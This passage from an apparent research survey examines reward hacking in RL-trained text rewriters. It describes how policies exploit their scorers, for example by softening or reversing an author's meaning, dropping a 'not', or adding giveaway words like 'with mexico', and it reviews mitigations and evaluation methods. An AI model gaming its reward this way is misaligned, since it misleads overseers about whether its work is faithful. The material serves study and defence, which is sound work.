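Moya and colleagues also worked out when q grows. One cause is that wrong but accepted responses contribute to each update in proportion to how common they are, so training pushes harder towards them as they become more common. The other is that changes to the network that make correct responses more likely than rejected ones may increase the likelihood of the shortcut even more.

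A simpler simulation varied the share of accepted responses that were wrong at the start. When 10% were wrong, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30%, correctness improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout.

This may be the most important finding for rewriting. Llama 3.1 already tends to restructure and soften the text it rewrites. If the reward can't distinguish a softened rewrite from a faithful one, training starts with many softened rewrites that it can reinforce. A policy first trained on faithful human edits starts with far fewer.

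However, the gap between acceptance and correctness in that experiment is not an estimate of how often a civil rewrite is unfaithful. The experimenters planted the shortcut in both the prompt and the training mixture, and the model was tiny. A digit string is also either right or wrong, while most bad rewrites keep part of the meaning, and a reward with a similarity term gives them somewhat less credit than faithful ones.

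CHERRL, the test environment in which Wang and colleagues added a known bias to a judge's ordinary score, is closer to rewriting because its tasks have no single right answer. Policies discovered some biases much earlier than others. They tended to find biases towards a certain tone or choice of words early, and biases towards self-praise later. Wang and colleagues explain that a policy finds a bias faster when the favoured feature already correlates with good answers. They suspect that no hacking appeared in the two remaining combinations because the favoured feature was too rare for the policy to come across.

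By that reasoning, a policy trained to rewrite arguments for appropriateness would easily find a bias toward hedged, open-minded phrasing. Appropriate arguments often contain such phrasing, so a classifier that overrates it would reward many early samples. This is a guess based on a different task. CHERRL's biases were also large and deliberate, and it used a language model's ordinary score as the truth. CHERRL shows how a policy finds and amplifies a known error, but not which errors an existing appropriateness classifier has.

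*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2023) describes three sources of undeserved reward in text generation: noisy labels, accidental correlations in the data, and outputs unlike those the reward model was trained on. A reward model can do well on its own test data and still amplify bad patterns during RL training. All three sources are plausible in rewriting. Annotators disagreed about which arguments were inappropriate, the word "game" happened to correlate with negative Amazon reviews, and the appropriateness classifier was trained on arguments that people wrote, not on a policy's rewrites.

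### What a firm verdict would need

The main results on argument rewriting compare finished models, but to show exploitation, researchers would need to follow each score through training, along with evidence from outside the reward. Moya and colleagues prove that, without outside knowledge about correctness, the complete record of a training run, including every response, score and gradient, is statistically the same whether the accepted responses are right or wrong. In rewriting, a person can add some of that knowledge by reading the logged rewrites next to the originals.

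An over-optimised policy may have been better at an earlier checkpoint. In 2024, Ziegenbein and colleagues used validation data to choose the best checkpoint of each policy. If the choice relied on automatic scores that share the reward's errors, it would favour the checkpoint that exploited those errors most. Human ratings of appropriateness at five or six points in training would show whether the ratings kept rising with the classifier's score or levelled off while the score kept rising.

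The scorers' errors also have to be independent. For example, in the 2026 study, Ziegenbein and colleagues broke down the similarity test's results by the fault each edit was meant to fix. Under the full reward, about 95% of edits passed for every kind of fault, and they take this as a sign that the policy stayed close to the original text.

The highest pass rate, 96.8%, was for edits that fix missing commitment, such as a refusal to consider other views, yet the paper says these edits require substantial changes in language. Either the policy found unusually small edits that make an author sound open-minded, or the test doesn't detect changes in how open-minded the author is. The pass rate can't show which, because the same test supplied the reward. People would have to read those 218 edits and mark whether the author still holds the same view.

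Wang and colleagues' method for dating the start of reward hacking could work for rewriting if human marks were used. They track the average gap between the biased and the ordinary score, and the percentage of high-scoring outputs that contain the shortcut. Hacking begins at the earliest step where both exceed a threshold. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds and take the most common step, so that the date doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting. For rewriting, the gap would be the classifier's score minus the readers' mark for the same property, on a common scale. The shortcut could be any specific fault that people can count, such as a missing "not" or a conclusion that takes no side.

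Counting specific faults also partly makes up for not having an exact true reward. Readers will still disagree about how appropriate an argument is and how much of its meaning a rewrite can acceptably lose, but they should agree much more often on whether the rewrite still opposes closing the library.

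## What reduces off-target rewriting?

Researchers have proposed many methods to stop a policy from exploiting its reward, but they tested most of them on chatbots, dialogue or mathematics. Few of these methods have results on text editing, and most of those results come from small tests.

### Keeping similarity above a floor

Constrained optimisation raises one score while keeping another above a chosen level. If the designer wants an average similarity of at least θ, training maximises

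average style + μ · (average similarity − θ)

During training, the weight μ rises while similarity is below θ and falls towards zero while similarity is above it. The designer picks the similarity level θ and doesn't have to guess which weight will produce it. That guess was hard in the 2024 experiment on arguments, where a small change in the weight had a large effect.

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tested the idea on everyday dialogue. GPT-2 wrote the next line of a conversation, and two scores measured how closely it matched the real next line, one for wording and one for intent. When they trained on either score alone, a separate evaluation score rose and then fell. They used the wording and intent scores at which the evaluation score peaked as targets.

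The two best methods kept the policy as close as possible to the original model while bringing both scores up to their targets, instead of maximising the scores. Both methods beat ordinary PPO with the best fixed weights from ten runs, and the better one was also more stable when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% too high or too low gave worse results.

Moskovitz and colleagues needed ten training runs to find the targets. When they instead adjusted the targets during training, they needed only one run of twice the length. Both methods require a trusted evaluation score, for which they used an average of other automatic measures rather than human ratings.

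Li and colleagues tried a version of the method with GRPO on mathematics, and it failed. In one test, a model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for a negative answer, although only about 5% of the problems have a negative answer. After training with the constrained reward, 99.9% of its answers were negative. It solved 3.5% of the problems in at least one of four attempts, down from 14.0% before training. A model trained with a reward that counted negativity only when the answer was correct solved 49.4%. This is only weak evidence against the original method, because Li and colleagues merged everything into one reward before GRPO standardised it, whereas Moskovitz and colleagues weighted a separate advantage for each score.

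No published study seems to have tested constrained reinforcement learning on toxicity or style rewriting. The nearest work on text editing adds constraints in other ways. *Controlled Text Generation as Continuous Optimization with Multiple Constraints* (2021) enforces a similarity threshold while an existing style-transfer model generates text. *So Different Yet So Alike! Constrained Unsupervised Text Style Transfer* (2022) adds constraints to the ordinary training loss and leaves reinforcement learning to future work.

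A floor on average similarity can also be met while many individual rewrites fall below it. If half the rewrites are near-copies with a similarity of 0.95 and half are bland versions at 0.55, the average is 0.75, which meets a floor of 0.75. The weight may also never settle. Moskovitz and colleagues note that their training procedure guarantees convergence only for the average over training, not for the final policy. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) addresses that problem. But no version of the method can stop a rewrite from dropping a "not" if the omission barely changes the similarity score.

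### Checking entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. A classifier can estimate whether the original entails the rewrite and whether the rewrite entails the original. Failure in the first direction means the rewrite added something, and failure in the second means it left something out.

Sancheti, Srinivasan and Rudinger (2022) used such a check as a reward in *Entailment Relation Aware Paraphrase Generation*. Their policy paraphrased sentences describing pictures, and an instruction specified whether the paraphrase should mean the same, be more general or be more specific. The table shows how often the check found the requested relation.

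| Training | Requested relation found |
| --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 65.5% |
| Entailment reward only | 96.8% |
| Similarity added | 94.7% |
| Reward for different wording added | 93.6% |
| Penalty for shortcuts added | 68.6% |
| Human paraphrases | 81.6% |

The policy scored well above the human paraphrases because it had learned tricks. It made sentences more specific by adding words such as "desert" or "with mexico", and more general by deleting most of their content. In one output, four girls "play outside with mexico". In another, a sentence about a shirtless man escorting a horse that pulls a carriage along a road became "a shirtless man escorts it".

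The deletion trick matters for detoxification, where a good rewrite is often more general than the original. An invented example of an original is "The councillors are idiots, and they should not close the library."

| Rewrite | Original entails it? | It entails the original? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The councillors should not close the library. | Yes | No |
| There is a library. | Yes | No |
| The councillors should close the library. | No | No |
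| The councillors should not close the library, which 3,000 people use. | No | No |

Checking entailment in both directions rejects all four rewrites, including the good one, because the insult it removes is also a claim. Checking only whether the original entails the rewrite catches the reversal and the invented fact, but it accepts "There is a library". To accept the good rewrite and reject "There is a library", the designer has to decide which claims a rewrite may drop and check that it entails the rest, though "Dubya was a moron" has no claims left to check once the insult is removed.

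The check requires two classifier runs per rewrite, and its errors add up because both answers have to be right. The classifier was right 92.3% of the time on its own test data, while the combined verdict matched the human labels for 81.6% of the paraphrase pairs. Accuracy would probably be lower on arguments, which are longer and less literal than picture descriptions.

This was text editing without a change of style. For style transfer, *RLPrompt* (2022) uses a related content score that measures how well the information in the original and the rewrite matches in both directions. It uses reinforcement learning to choose the words of a prompt and leaves the rewriting model unchanged.

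### Retraining the scorers on the policy's outputs

A fixed scorer never learns from the policy's tricks. Retraining it on the policy's own outputs, with fresh labels, can correct this.

Sancheti and colleagues' system penalizes shortcuts in a similar way. A second classifier learns to predict the result of the entailment check from the paraphrase alone. If its prediction is correct, the paraphrase probably contains a giveaway such as "with mexico", and the reward goes down. This classifier keeps training alongside the policy, so it can detect new shortcuts. The penalty made shortcuts less common, and the relation still matched slightly more often than before reinforcement learning. Liu, Neubig and Wieting's retrained sentiment classifier likewise removed most of the misplaced uses of "game".

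Ziegenbein and colleagues (2026) first trained their fluency classifier on 7,804 examples from human revisions. It handled the policy's edits poorly, so they added edits labelled by Gemini to the training data. They give no figures for the classifier without the added data, so the size of the improvement is unknown. The final classifier reached 88% precision, compared with 79.5% for Gemini and 44.2% for a rule-based grammar checker. The test set apparently includes some of Gemini's labels, so the comparison isn't fully independent.

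Gemini was instructed to label edits only by whether the new sentence was at least as fluent as the old one, so an edit that drops a "not" would get a good label. Ziegenbein and colleagues did not retrain the similarity test in this way, although that test should detect changes in meaning.

The most thorough study of repeated retraining used general instruction following rather than text editing. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) trained a small policy model and used a much larger reward model in place of human judges. In each of four rounds, they collected new preferences on the latest policy's outputs, retrained a small reward model and trained the policy again. In the first round, the larger reward model's score fell below zero once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. After four rounds, the score stayed positive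 even at high divergence, provided each round restarted from the original policy.

When a round continued from the previous policy instead of restarting from the reference model, training couldn't undo the damage, and the average score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. So a team that finds its rewriter has learned to neutralise arguments should probably fix the scorer and start again from the reference model. The best version kept the preferences from every round, but most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Each round also needs another full training run and new labels, which in a real project would have to come from people who compare meanings.

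### Using several scorers

An ensemble scores each output with several models and takes either the average or the lowest score. If the models make different mistakes, a bad output gets a high reward only when all of them score it too high.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed combining several reward models for chatbots, although Wolf and colleagues describe its gains from simple averaging as limited. In their own experiment, Wolf and colleagues combined the reward models from successive rounds. With 70-million-parameter reward models, the average did no better than the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, both the average and the lowest score came close to the best method by the fourth round. The drawback is that every output has to go through every model during training.

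Scorers of the same kind often make the same mistakes. Suppose three embedding models give similarity scores of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.84 to a rewrite that reverses the source's meaning, and 0.80, 0.78 and 0.75 to a faithful paraphrase. Using the lowest score as the reward still ranks the reversed rewrite higher, 0.84 to 0.75. Adding an entailment classifier that gives the reversed rewrite 0.02 would change the result, but adding a fourth embedding model probably would not.

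DetoxLLM is the closest case in text editing. It filtered its training pairs with six toxicity classifiers, but they couldn't prevent drift because none of them measured meaning.

### Stopping early

Early stopping keeps the checkpoint from around the peak of the over-optimisation curve. Lambert, in a lecture on reinforcement learning from human feedback, describes this curve as a recurring pattern in training runs. In Wolf and colleagues' first round, stopping before the divergence reached 200 would have avoided the collapse.

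The peak is hard to find. One way is to collect human ratings regularly during training, which Moskovitz and colleagues call simple but expensive. *InfoRM* (2024) proposes a cheaper warning sign, calculated from the reward model's internal representation of the outputs. It reports that this sign detected over-optimisation on a wide range of datasets.

A composite reward may have no single good stopping point. In the dialogue experiment, the wording and intent scores stopped being useful at different times, and the best levels for the two scores together differed from the best level for each alone. *The Perfect Blend* similarly calls a uniform stopping point impractical because each reward model can have its own flaws. In rewriting, the similarity score might become misleading while the policy is still learning to remove insults.

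Stopping early can't help if training makes the rewrites worse from the first step. The scorer used to decide when to stop needs to be independent of the reward.

### Rewriting without online reinforcement learning

The simplest alternative is to prompt a strong model. In the 2026 comparison, GPT-5 made about 12 edits per argument and the trained Llama model about 8. If software applied only the edits that passed all three tests, GPT-5 would make slightly more arguments appropriate than the trained model, but with a slightly lower BERTScore (0.807 against 0.842). So using the edit tests as a filter seems to provide most of their benefit without training the rewriter.

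Training took 72 hours on four high-end processors, but the model is small enough for an organisation to run itself. The filter has the same faults as the reward. It tests edits one at a time and may accept one that reverses the meaning.

Direct preference optimisation takes less compute than PPO or GRPO because its pairs of better and worse rewrites can be fixed in advance. People can also inspect the pairs before training. The method gave good results in Mustakova and Sorokin's work on Russian text simplification. But if a program picks the pairs, its errors enter the training data. In the earlier library example, a program using the reward would label "The city should close the library" as the better text and the rude but accurate original as the worse one.

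Choosing the best of several samples needs no training of the rewriter at all. The model writes n versions, and a score picks one. This can amplify a flaw quickly. Suppose a model reverses the author's meaning in 5% of its rewrites, and the score always ranks those highest. The chance of picking a reversed rewrite is then

1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ

which is 19% for four samples, 64% for 20 and over 99% for 100. Best-of-n does have one safety limit that reinforcement learning lacks, since it can make any given text at most n times as likely as before. Gibberish that the model writes once in a billion attempts stays negligible.

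Sancheti and colleagues tested this on paraphrasing. They took a model trained on ordinary paraphrase pairs, sampled 20 outputs per sentence and kept the one with the highest combined score for entailment, similarity and difference in wording. People then rated 25 outputs per system, scoring similarity and grammar out of 5.

| System | Right relation, by the check | Right relation, by people | Similarity | Grammar |
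| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary model, one output | not measured | not measured | 3.87 | 4.83 |
| Ordinary model, best of 20 | 66.9% | 28% | 3.05 | 4.27 |
| Trained on pairs labelled by relation | 70.2% | 48% | 3.80 | 4.68 |
| Reinforcement learning with the shortcut penalty | 68.6% | 64% | 3.95 | 4.42 |

Selection scored almost as well as the other methods on the check, but people found the right relation in only 7 of 25 outputs. They also rated the selected outputs lower for similarity and grammar than the ordinary model's single outputs. Some of that loss may come from random sampling, which tends to produce rougher sentences. The check and the human judgments differed least for the reinforcement learning policy, perhaps because its reward included the penalty for shortcuts. With 25 outputs per method, only the largest differences are meaningful.

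### An evaluation recipe

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment, recommends judging a trained model with human ratings kept out of training, along with adversarial and safety tests. For rewriting, a reasonable minimum has five parts:

1. **Score the unchanged originals.** Sancheti and colleagues used an overlap measure designed to penalise copying, and copying the input still scored 21.1, against 14.4 for their reinforcement learning system. A measure that ranks copying above real rewriting can't show progress.
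2. **Use an independent scorer.** It should have had no part in the reward, the choice of checkpoint or the selection of samples. To see whether it can detect a change of meaning, add or remove a "not" in some good rewrites and check whether the score falls sharply.
3. **Check the stance.** Have people note which side each text takes and the main reason it gives, reading the original and the rewrite separately, and then compare the notes. If 100 pairs contain no reversals, the true rate could still be about 3%.
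4. **Score each rewrite on everything at once.** If 80% of rewrites are civil and 80% are faithful, the share that are both could be anywhere from 60% to 80%. Report the share of rewrites that are civil, faithful and fluent together, as well as the separate averages.
5. **Ask both readers and authors.** Readers can say which version they would rather see in the discussion. Authors, working with their own texts, can say whether they would post the rewrite under their name and which changes they would undo. Report the two sets of ratings separately, because an average would hide any conflict between them.
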